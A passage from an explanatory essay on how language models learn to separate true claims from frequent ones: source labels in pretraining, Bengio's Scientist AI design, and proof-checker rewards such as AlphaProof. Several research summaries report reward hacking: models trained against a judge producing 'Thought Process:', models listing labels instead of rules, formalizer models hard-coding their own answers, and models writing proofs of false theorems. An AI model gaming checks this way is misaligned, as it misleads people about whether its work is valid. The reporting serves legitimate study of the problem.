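The marker was one extra token at the start of each useful biography. The token had no meaning before training, so the model had to learn from the data that the text after it was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting Wikipedia's domain name before every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest adding domain names to all pretraining text.

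The junk biographies, however, were as accurate as the useful ones. They differed only in that the same person came up again less often, so the marker identified text whose facts would recur. A marker would presumably give the same advantage to a website that repeats the same false claims hundreds of times. The experiment is good evidence that labels can keep useful text from being crowded out, but it doesn't test whether they help a model choose between a true statement and a false one.

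### Web addresses and other labels in pretraining

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) later applied source labels to real text. Its method, MeCo, puts each document's web address in front of the document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses no labels, so that the model also works without them.

Adding web addresses to the training text can make pretraining considerably more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, averaged over nine tests. Quality scores and labels for topic or format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found the same saving with addresses and also with fine-grained quality scores, but again no effect from coarse labels. Such labels may add little that a model can't infer from the first few sentences of a document.

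Source labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) generated text from artificial grammars, so that the hidden properties of each document were known. Models trained with labels did better than models trained without them when the prompt was long, but worse when it was short, because the labels had made them less able to infer the hidden properties from a small amount of text. This is a drawback in ordinary use, where questions are often short and carry no source label.

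At least one released model, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), was trained this way. Each training document was preceded by a line giving its type, language, domain and source. At first the model was trained to predict this line as well as the document. Later the line stayed in place but was left out of the loss, which is the same as giving its tokens a weight of 0.

The benefits of source labels depend on what they distinguish. *MAPLE* (2026) found that keeping the source of news articles modestly but consistently improved performance on questions whose answers vary by place. Most of the benefit probably came from web addresses, which can reveal the country and the outlet. These questions have several correct answers, each for a different reader, so the label resolves an ambiguity rather than a dispute about the facts.

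There is less evidence that source labels help with logical reasoning. *KoCo* (2026) trained models with labels for source and content, then put "academic" and "pedagogical" before the questions in LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Suitable labels raised the average score across several tests, but the LogiQA scores reported with labels were still between 25% and 26%, about what guessing among four options would give.

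### Learning which tag to rely on

These pretraining experiments usually measured success by scores on general tests. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested reliability more directly. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions that each linked a string to a name. If "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, the definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag with no prior meaning.

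The training text also contained questions and answers about the strings. The answers always fitted the person named in definitions with one tag, so xyz was a queen, and never fitted the person named in definitions with the other. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new strings, using both tags but including no questions about those strings. When they later asked it questions about the new strings, the model answered better when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it held over 20 repetitions.

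During training, the model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but the tags affected how much it used a definition afterwards. Comparing losses on the definitions would have missed this effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Learning a definition and learning the answers to related questions each shift the model's parameters in some direction. After the first stage, these directions were more similar for definitions with the reliable tag, so training on a new one also improved the related answers. The researchers don't know exactly why this happens.

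A model can learn to give a tag more weight than better evidence. In one version of the experiment, the tag correctly indicated whether a definition was accurate 95% of the time. The model absorbed wrong definitions with the usually reliable tag more readily than correct definitions with the usually unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong definitions.

The researchers can't explain why, when asked which name a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. It may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one. When the researchers combined the two stages of training, the model did better with the reliable tag. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size. All the datasets were artificial.

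### Formal style as a substitute for a label

Most documents carry no tag, but a model can use their style instead. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two contradictory biographies of each, in different styles. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on five versions of each biography, then measured how often the model gave the higher probability to the facts from a particular style. A model with no preference would do so 50% of the time.

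| Styles compared | Facts from the first style more probable |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over novels persisted when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so the model was not just matching styles. The preference for newspapers over social media increased with model size.

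To see where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. Other biographies, with no named source, agreed with one group or the other. The model had almost no preference when both groups had equal support, but when one had more, the model preferred that group even on people for whom there was no supporting text. Further training with supporting text could also remove the model's preference for newspaper style over novels, and reversed it when nine tenths of that text agreed with the novels.

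The model had therefore learned which style agreed with the majority. This helps when errors are scattered, but it does harm when most writers make the same error, as with the coherent errors in Krestnikov's experiments. The model also learned this during further training, so the result doesn't establish that its original preference for newspapers arose in the same way.

The names of respected institutions may matter less than style. *Believe It or Not* rewrote its documents about invented facts to cite well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or none, and found no strong effect on how far the model adopted the facts. Replacing technical language with everyday words did reduce adoption on some tests. A source's reputation may have mattered less here because no other source in these documents contradicted the invented fact, whereas the two styles in Li and colleagues' experiments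 always disagreed.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models prompts containing conflicting information from different sources. They found that the models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's claim within the same prompt was enough to reverse this preference.

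### Statements marked as false

Warning a model after training that a statement it learned is false has little effect. When *Believe It or Not* told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, their acceptance of the invented facts fell only slightly.

A marker in the training text itself may only partly work. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not" and trained a model on the definitions alone. The model had absorbed the "is" definitions better when asked for the name behind a string, but not when asked about details such as the country where the person had lived. The words "is not" apparently did not stop the model from connecting the string with facts about the person.

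The training objective may explain this. Suppose a document begins with a disclaimer and then states that gravity follows an inverse cube law. To lower its loss, the model has to give the word "cube" a high probability at that point. The model could use the disclaimer to confine this prediction to documents marked as false, but if no such document is followed by a question about gravity, nothing in the training penalises the model for using the false law elsewhere. A developer could give the false words a loss weight of 0 and train only on the disclaimer and the correction.

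Developers can also correct false statements before training on them. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The correction removed most of the effect, though the numbers are small.

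What follows a label in training also matters more than the label's wording. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model on documents about thousands of invented facts. They put a tag stating the fact before each document, which then treated the fact as true. They mixed in some true facts so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on a new false statement in the tag, without mentioning the tag, in 86% of simple tests, up from 9% before training. A label that a model has learned to rely on can therefore also lead it to act on a falsehood, so developers would need to control who can attach the label.

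### One label for many statements

A source label applies equally to everything in the document. If a field guide contains the statements that every bird can fly and that penguins cannot, both have the same label, although they can't both be true. A model may learn from the label that nine in ten of the guide's statements are correct, but not which ones.

This is a particular problem for logic because an argument's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. A good logic textbook contains valid arguments, but also the pope argument as an example of a mistake. Giving the book a high weight or a trusted label strengthens the invalid argument along with the valid ones. To learn the difference, the model has to use the textbook's statement that the pope argument is invalid.

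## Can a model be trained to separate what was said from what is so?

A model could learn this distinction if its training data recorded each sentence as something a source said, and if training also required the model to estimate whether the sentence is true. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal, have designed a system called the Scientist AI on this principle. No one appears to have published a test of a model trained this way.

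*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about safety. It proposes a system that predicts honestly and has no goals of its own. The safety argument depends on an account of how the system would learn what is true, and that account also applies to theorems, falsehoods and nonsense.

### Records that are true even when the claim is false

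The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05. An ordinary language model instead gives probabilities for the next token.

Before training, a program rewrites the raw text as two kinds of records. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records what a particular source said, with the place and date. Even the claims in a scientific paper normally become communication acts.

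For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, rather than presenting the claim on its own. In an older example from *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though what he wrote is false.

Rewriting each statement as a record of who said it removes the contradictions from the data. If 70 documents say that some birds cannot fly and 30 say that every bird can, the statements conflict, but the 100 records of who said what are all true. The model can then use every record as evidence without treating every claim as true.

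### Adding the truth of the claim as a hidden variable

From the records alone, a model would learn only who says what. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might explain a record. Whenever a source asserts X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals. Whether X is true is a hidden variable, which no record reports directly and the model has to infer. The Explainer can also propose other explanations, such as that the source was lying or had copied someone else.

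The Predictor gives each of these statements a probability, and training moves the probabilities towards the ones that follow from all the evidence. By Bayes' rule,

P(X | D) = P(D | X) · P(X) / P(D),

where D stands for all the records and P(X) is the prior, the probability of X before the model has seen any of them. The result is called the posterior. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours explanations with short descriptions, and they require a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior, not the share of documents that give each answer. They have not yet written the program that would turn raw text into records, and describe only what it must do.

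A user could then ask questions in either format. Bengio (2025) explained in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about an earlier version of the design, that asking what somebody would say gets the same kind of answer a language model gives, while asking in the factual format gets what the system itself has inferred.

### One claim and three sources

An example with invented figures shows why repeating a claim need not make it more credible. Let X be the claim that a little-known island bird cannot fly. Most birds can, so the prior probability of X is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Three websites, A, B and C, all state X. A website whose writer judges the claim independently states X with a probability of 0.8 if X is true and 0.2 if X is false, and otherwise states the opposite.

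Each independent statement multiplies the odds of X by 0.8/0.2, which is 4. The odds are 1 to 1 after A's statement, 4 to 1 after B's, and 16 to 1 after C's, so X has a probability of 94%.

Now suppose that B and C copied A. They would have repeated A's statement whether or not it was true, so their statements multiply the odds by 1. The probability of X stays at 50%, and fifty more copies would not change it.

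The table also shows what happens if a fourth website, which certainly judged for itself, says that the bird can fly.

| How B and C produced their statements | A, B and C state X | A fourth website denies X |
|---|---|---|
| Each judged for itself | 94% | 80% |
| Each had an even chance of copying A or judging for itself | 69% | 36% |
| Both copied A | 50% | 20% |
| Unknown: an even chance that both copied or neither did | 61% | 28% |

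A model that only matched frequencies would give X a 75% probability in every row of the last column, because three of the four texts state X.

In the bottom row, the three websites' agreement also raises the model's probability of copying from 50% to 75%, because they are more likely to agree if two of them copied the third. The same misprint on all three would raise it further.

The calculation is sensitive to small mistakes about copying when a claim is widespread. Suppose 100 websites state X, and 99 copied the first. If the model assumes that each of the 99 had a 10% chance of judging for itself, each statement multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.92, or about 1.07. One such statement barely changes the probability of X, but 99 raise it from 50% to 99.8%.

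Fornasiere and colleagues claim that flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat" would not necessarily change the model's beliefs about the Earth. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said this is because the sentence is better explained as coming from a group of people with false beliefs. That explanation is better because there is so much other evidence about the Earth, whereas there may be none about the island bird.

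The model also has to learn how reliable the websites are. Their agreement alone could mean that they are usually right and the bird cannot fly, or that they are usually wrong and it can. If the second explanation swaps the 0.8 and the 0.2, the three statements are equally probable under both, so only the priors or evidence from outside the websites can favor one over the other. For example, if the factual records include 100 measurements that a website also reported, and it reported 80 of them correctly, the model can estimate that website's reliability at 0.8.

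### A theorem, a fallacy and a string of symbols

The scheme treats valid statements, false ones and nonsense differently, as three examples show.

| Text | Record | Hidden variable | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x (Fx ∨ ¬Fx), with a checked proof | Fact: this formula is valid | None needed | 1 |
| "All F are G; a is G; therefore a is F", in a student's essay | The student claimed that this argument is valid | "This argument is valid" | 0, once a program has checked a countermodel |
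| ∀ → (x B, in a forum post | Someone posted these symbols | None | None |

If the theorem appeared in a textbook without a checked proof, it would be a communication act, and the model would have to estimate whether the formula is valid. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Explainer could propose a proof sketch as a hidden variable. The Predictor would judge the statements in the sketch and then use them to judge the theorem, which might justify more confidence than an immediate guess. No program can decide validity for every formula, so some answers would have to stay near the middle, which Bengio and colleagues interpret as "unknown".

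The student's fallacy stays in the data, where it helps the model learn that people make this mistake. The same method could also handle the logic textbook that prints the pope argument, because a communication act could record that the book called the argument invalid. The rewriting program would have to distinguish quoting an argument from endorsing it.

The string of symbols makes no claim, so the model has nothing to assign a probability of truth to. Bengio and colleagues treat "Hello!" the same way. "All raths are uffish" is harder because it looks like a claim. If the program wrongly added a hidden variable for it, no evidence would bear on that variable, and its probability should stay close to the prior.

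The scheme separates true statements from false ones, but by itself it does not separate valid statements from those that just happen to be true. "Some birds cannot fly" is not logically valid, but it should also get a probability close to 1. To check whether a formula is valid, a user has to ask about a different statement, "This formula is valid", which has its own probability.

The framework also enforces only part of logic. Its formal language includes "not" and "and", so a statement and its negation can never both be true. But it treats a sentence with "every" or "some" as a single item with its own truth value. The definitions don't make "every bird can fly" false when "penguins are birds that cannot fly" is true, so the model would have to learn this connection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet handle logical constraints natively.

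### Subjects with few marked facts

The training data would contain few factual records outside mathematics, computing and measurement. Most writing about history or psychology would enter the data as communication acts, so a model might learn to use the factual format for physics and nothing else.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the hidden variables provide the missing practice. The model has to estimate the truth of X every time someone asserts X, whatever the subject. They also expect facts to be the best explanations of what people say, because facts usually cause beliefs. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that one fact can explain reports from many authors in many contexts.

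This is persuasive for chemistry but less so for subjects where the facts have little influence on what people write. Astrologers, for example, may agree with each other because they read the same books. Practice also doesn't guarantee that the model learns the intended meaning of "X is true". In a field with no factual records, nothing directly corrects the model's estimates, and it might learn to use "X is true" to mean roughly "reputable sources say X".

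The authors argue that a wrong meaning would take more information to store. The same words describe both the fact and the content of what people claim, and their meaning has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements across the whole corpus. But "reputable sources say X" would fit most of these too. It would give different answers from "X is true" only where reputable sources are wrong, as with the uncorrected errors in official legal texts. When asked in his 2025 talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the possibility that the meaning of the hidden variables drifts, which he said he couldn't completely rule out.

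The boundary of the factual category is also unclear. Bengio and colleagues limit it to measurements, program outputs and proven statements, but one of their examples of a factual record is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is a conclusion from many measurements. LawZero adds the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both are true, but if developers include well-established conclusions, they have to decide which ones qualify. Mistakes would be serious because factual records are given a probability of 1, which no later testimony can lower under Bayes' rule. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend checks on the data and more cautious answers where errors matter.

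### Too many possibilities to calculate

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Just 300 true-or-false statements have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of truth values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the design allows for any statement that people can express in language.

Bengio and colleagues accept this and claim accuracy only in the limit of enough data and computing power. In practice, the Explainer would select a few relevant hidden variables, and the system would average the Predictor's answers over several such selections. When the remaining uncertainty is large, the system should decline to answer.

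They pay particular attention to unjustified confidence, such as when the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 95% but the posterior is below 90%. They prove that such cases become vanishingly rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face, which is what a sceptic would doubt. The posterior can also be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is badly chosen.

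### Claims with no agreed truth value

Some philosophers hold that moral statements are neither true nor false. The authors reply that their data do not depend on this question, because it is either true or false that a certain person said "torture is wrong", even if the statement itself is neither. They claim accuracy only for statements that have a definite truth value and do not promise that the system would discover moral truths.

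This settles how to record the sentence, but someone still has to decide whether "torture is wrong" is a claim or only expresses an attitude, or design a program that decides. If it is a claim, the Explainer has to add its truth as a hidden variable. Otherwise, there is no such variable to add.

Disputes about logic are easier to handle. Even intuitionists, who reject "P or not P", can agree that it is provable in classical logic. A factual record could therefore specify which logic a proof holds in.

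### What nobody has tested

Bengio and colleagues call two of their premises empirical. They assume that factual hidden variables will play a central part in the explanations the model finds, and that the model will understand factual statements as intended, including in fields where it has mostly seen communication acts. They propose to test this with pairs of questions that differ only in format, with paraphrases and translations, and with statements that contradict or imply each other. They also claim that the system could in principle predict text as well as a language model, but have not tested this experimentally.

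LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, also describes experiments as proposals. LawZero's list of publications, *Research*, includes an experiment on whether language models can detect interference with their internal activations, but no test of a Predictor trained on the rewritten data. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that small-scale demonstrations were still needed, and agreed that the plan was to build a rough version first. The mathematical guarantees would probably not apply to that version.

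The full design starts from a network with random parameters, although Bengio and colleagues say that further training of an existing language model could also provide evidence. That would take less compute, but the results would be harder to interpret because the model may already separate true statements from false ones from its next-token training. To measure what the new method adds, researchers would have to train a copy of the same model on the same text in its original form.

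## What do proof checkers add as a training signal?

Proof checkers can be used to reward a model for valid reasoning, even though the loss formula has no term for validity. Systems trained this way have found proofs for difficult competition problems. But a checker verifies only the formal statement it receives, and most factual claims have no checker.

### Rewarding the proofs that pass

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Developers speak of "verifiable rewards" when a program calculates the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such rewards and describe the usual procedure. The model writes several answers to one problem. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0 after comparing it with a known solution, running it on tests or checking it as a formal proof. The answers that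 score above the group's average become more probable and the others less so. In a common method called GRPO, the strength of the push on answer i is its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

where rᵢ is its reward.

Suppose a model can write only four proofs of a statement, each with a probability of 25%, and it writes each one once. The checker accepts two, which get a reward of 1, and rejects the other two, which get 0. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage A is +1 for the accepted proofs and −1 for the rejected ones. In this simple case, an update multiplies each probability by e^(sA), where s is the step size (0.5 in the table), and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

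| Proof | Checker | Advantage | Probability after the update | After next-token training on the same four texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts | +1 | 36.6% | 25% |
| 2 | Accepts | +1 | 36.6% | 25% |
| 3 | Rejects | −1 | 13.4% | 25% |
| 4 | Rejects | −1 | 13.4% | 25% |

Next-token training on all four proofs changes nothing here, because the model already gives each proof a probability of a quarter, which matches its share of the text. Instead of using rewards, the developer could discard the two rejected proofs and run next-token training on the rest, which would move the model in the same direction. In both cases, the information about validity comes from the checker's verdicts.

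If all four proofs pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero. A model therefore learns nothing from its attempts at a hard theorem if none of them succeed.

### Persuasive answers and unreliable checkers

Many chat models learn from human ratings instead. A rater who can't find the flaw in a well-written proof may reward it, whereas the quality of the writing doesn't affect a proof checker's result. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) cites work by Sharma and colleagues which found that human feedback and the models trained to predict it favour persuasive but untruthful answers. This fits the *Machine Bullshit* finding that training on human ratings is associated with more misleading statements.

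Language model judges can be even easier to satisfy than people. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approved an answer consisting of a single colon. In one experiment, after a model was trained against a judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:".

Occasional mistakes by a checker need not ruin training. Let a be the share of wrong answers that it accepts and b the share of right answers that it rejects. If the mistakes are otherwise random, the average reward is 1 − b for a right answer and a for a wrong one. The difference between them,

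J = 1 − a − b,

determines how much the reward favours right answers. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so J was only 0.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematical problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. With half the rewards reversed, J was zero and the model did not learn.

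A checker's mistakes do much more harm when a model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues made a checker for arithmetic answers accept responses containing the word "python", and the model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy instead of 85.6%. Krestnikov found a similar contrast between scattered and coherent errors.

A checker can also accept correct answers that nobody listed in advance. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about cause and effect that have several valid answers. A program that tested validity chose a valid answer 42.1% of the time, while a language model acting as judge did so about 30% of the time. The program had an advantage because it used the same criterion as the final grading. But in an audited subset, 11 of its 21 valid choices differed from the benchmark's listed answer,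 so grading with an answer key would have marked them wrong.

### How AlphaProof learned

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind built around the proof checker Lean. Lean displays the current assumptions and the goals still to be proved. The user enters a command, called a tactic, that performs one step of the proof. In a proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P", for example, one tactic adds "P and Q" to the assumptions and another splits the goal into proving Q and proving P. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network takes this display as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program uses the suggestions and estimates to decide which lines of proof to explore.

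The network began with next-token training on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean. Far more problems exist in ordinary language than in Lean, so the researchers used a version of Google's Gemini to translate about 1 million of them into about 80 million Lean statements.

Many of these translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. For example, if the translation is "n² is greater than n for every whole number n", AlphaProof can disprove it with n = 1. The training program picked at random whether AlphaProof should attempt a proof or a disproof. AlphaProof lost one point for each tactic it used, which encouraged short proofs. An attempt ended with a proof, a disproof or a timeout.

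AlphaProof then trained on the steps of its successful proofs and disproofs and discarded the failed attempts. Human examples made up one tenth of the training mix. It learned to predict tactics with the same cross-entropy loss that language models use on ordinary text. The main difference from ordinary language model training was that Lean had verified every proof and disproof in the data. The disproofs also gave the system negative examples, which are often necessary according to the theory of learning from examples.

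The table shows the share of problems that AlphaProof solved on three sets outside its training data, with increasing amounts of computing time on TPUs, Google's specialised chips. People had translated all the problems by hand.

| Average computing per problem | High-school competitions | Past International Mathematical Olympiads | Putnam, a competition for undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
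| 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

For the results in the last two rows, AlphaProof kept training during the test, using variants of the problems it was trying to solve. The best earlier result on these Putnam problems was 5.3%.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. It needed two to three days for each, far longer than contestants have. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

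Newer systems do better on comparable competitions. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. AxiomProver and another system, Aristotle, have each also written Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

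These results show that a model can learn to find valid proofs, many of them unlike anything in its training text. But AlphaProof's network only suggests Lean tactics and estimates difficulty, so the results aren't evidence that such a model gives more weight to valid arguments in ordinary prose.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

Most verifiable rewards are less strict than Lean's verdict because they depend only on the final answer. This is a serious weakness in logic. Suppose a model is asked whether an argument is valid, and it reasons correctly in half its attempts and guesses in the other half. Half the guesses are right, so a third of the rewarded attempts are guesses. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a large number. Requiring the model to support every verdict on validity with a proof or a countermodel would remove most of the problem.

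Models do exploit this weakness. Helff and colleagues, whose study Gupta and Joshi include, examined tasks in which a model sees labelled examples and must find the logical rule behind them. The checker tested only whether the output gave the right labels. Models trained with verifiable rewards learned to list the labels instead of stating a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A stricter checker kept the gap between the reward and real success near zero.

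Another option is to have a second model score every step. But in one experiment, the scoring model rewarded wording as well as logic. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the reward it had gained disappeared.

### Gains from random rewards

When accuracy rises during training, rewarding correct answers may not be the cause. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where its initial score was 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points.

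Random rewards raise and lower the probability of answers regardless of their content, so the changes should roughly cancel out. Shao and colleagues argue in a later revision that they don't quite cancel, because GRPO limits how far an update can change an answer's probability, and this limit favours what the model already tends to do. For example, the model already tended to reason by writing computer code, without running it, and the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without.

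The switch to code can't explain the whole increase. If the model had used code in every answer with the same 60.9% accuracy, its score would have risen by only 11.5 points.

Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the experiment on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with the model's, and proposes that random rewards work mainly by changing how varied the model's answers are.

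A third explanation is that some models are easier to improve than others. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two saved copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of the main pretraining stage and one from slightly later, when the training text included more mathematics and other selected material. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later copy, that copy's accuracy on new arithmetic problems rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points, and the earlier copy's by 2.9. Contamination is an unlikely cause because a program generated the problems. However, the results varied greatly between runs, and only some runs had large gains.

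The gains from training may also be smaller than reported. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the starting scores in several such studies, including the one by Shao and colleagues. They argue that to support a claim of improved reasoning, a trained model should at least score higher than the untrained model does with a better prompt.

These disputes are about why a model's score rose and don't cast doubt on AlphaProof's proofs, since Lean checked each one. But when a model gives only final answers, a gain is evidence of learning from correctness only if it clearly exceeds the gain from random rewards. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score by 7.7 points more than random rewards did. With the original OLMo-2 model, Shao and colleagues found gains only from correct rewards, so what such an experiment seems to show can depend on the model used.

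### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what was intended. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. If a translator forgets this, Lean will accept a proof that 2 − 3 = 0 and a disproof of the familiar rule that a − b + b = a.

Before the 2024 Olympiad, Hubert and colleagues tested how often their system translated a problem into Lean correctly on its first attempt. Lean experts judged it right on 60% of 50 Olympiad problems and 64% of 50 Putnam problems. On the Olympiad problems, it did best in algebra (81%) and worst in combinatorics (33%). Mistranslations do little harm in training, because a model can still learn from a statement that doesn't match the original problem, but they matter to someone who wants an answer to a particular question.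 For the Olympiad itself, experts wrote the Lean statements by hand.

Measurements reported in 2026 are better but still short of Lean's own reliability. Gupta and Joshi review a system that translates a model's answer into Lean and approves the answer if it finds a proof. Of the answers it approves, 84.5% are correct. For *LogicGraph*, Wu and colleagues combined a translating model with a theorem prover, and the combination agreed with human experts on 95% of whole proofs. Those proofs were about everyday situations, such as who may enter a vault, which are easier to translate than research mathematics.

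Even statements that people have prepared carefully contain mistakes. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five sets of Lean problems and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which they confirmed by machine. Some statements were true for trivial reasons, which inflates a prover's score, and others could not be proved.

A translating model can also write its own answer into the formal version. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, asked three models to turn scheduling problems and puzzles into programs that search for a solution. In 9% of the programs that ran, the model had built in at least part of an answer from its own reasoning, and 47 programs only printed an answer. Such a program passes a test of its output whenever the model's answer is right, even though no independent search has confirmed that answer. The researchers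 then hid the numbers and names behind placeholders until the program ran, which removed 97% of the models' attempts to solve the problems themselves.

### Proofs of false theorems

Without a checker, models often "prove" false statements. To measure this, Petrov and colleagues took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a language model alter them into plausible but false statements. A former Olympiad medallist checked the results, which left 504 problems. One original problem asks for all functions with a certain property, and the altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero function with that property exists, although none does.

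GPT-5, the best of the ten models, tried to prove the false statement in 29.0% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 70.2%. Another language model classified the answers, agreeing with human labels 95% of the time. The models tested are from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Difficulty seems to be part of the cause. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not. Petrov and colleagues say that all the models show a substantial difference, but the figures for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were 42.4% and 43.2%.

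The wording of the task may also mislead the models, since a request to prove something implies that it is true. If training rewards models only on problems that have a solution, it never rewards them for rejecting the question. AlphaProof had to attempt disproofs as well as proofs, which helped at the Olympiad. For problems that asked for an answer before a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. In Petrov and colleagues' tests, instructing the model and training it further on examples reduced the number of false proofs but did not eliminate them.

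### Unproved statements and unverifiable ones

Failure to find a proof doesn't show that a statement is false or an argument invalid. Even with its largest computing budget, AlphaProof failed on 41.7% of the past Olympiad problems, all of which people have solved. Labelling those statements "invalid" in training would have taught the system errors, which is why AlphaProof discards its timeouts. More computing time leaves fewer cases unresolved, but no time limit would make every failure conclusive, because validity is undecidable.

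To be sure that an argument is invalid, one needs a countermodel. Lean can help verify it, because Lean's language can describe both finite and infinite domains.

Most factual claims have no comparable test. Lean can confirm that "some birds cannot fly" follows from "penguins are birds", "penguins cannot fly" and "there are penguins", but it takes these premises as given. It would also accept the toaster argument. A program could look penguins up in a database, but the database contains only what somebody recorded, and reference answers can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular programming test.

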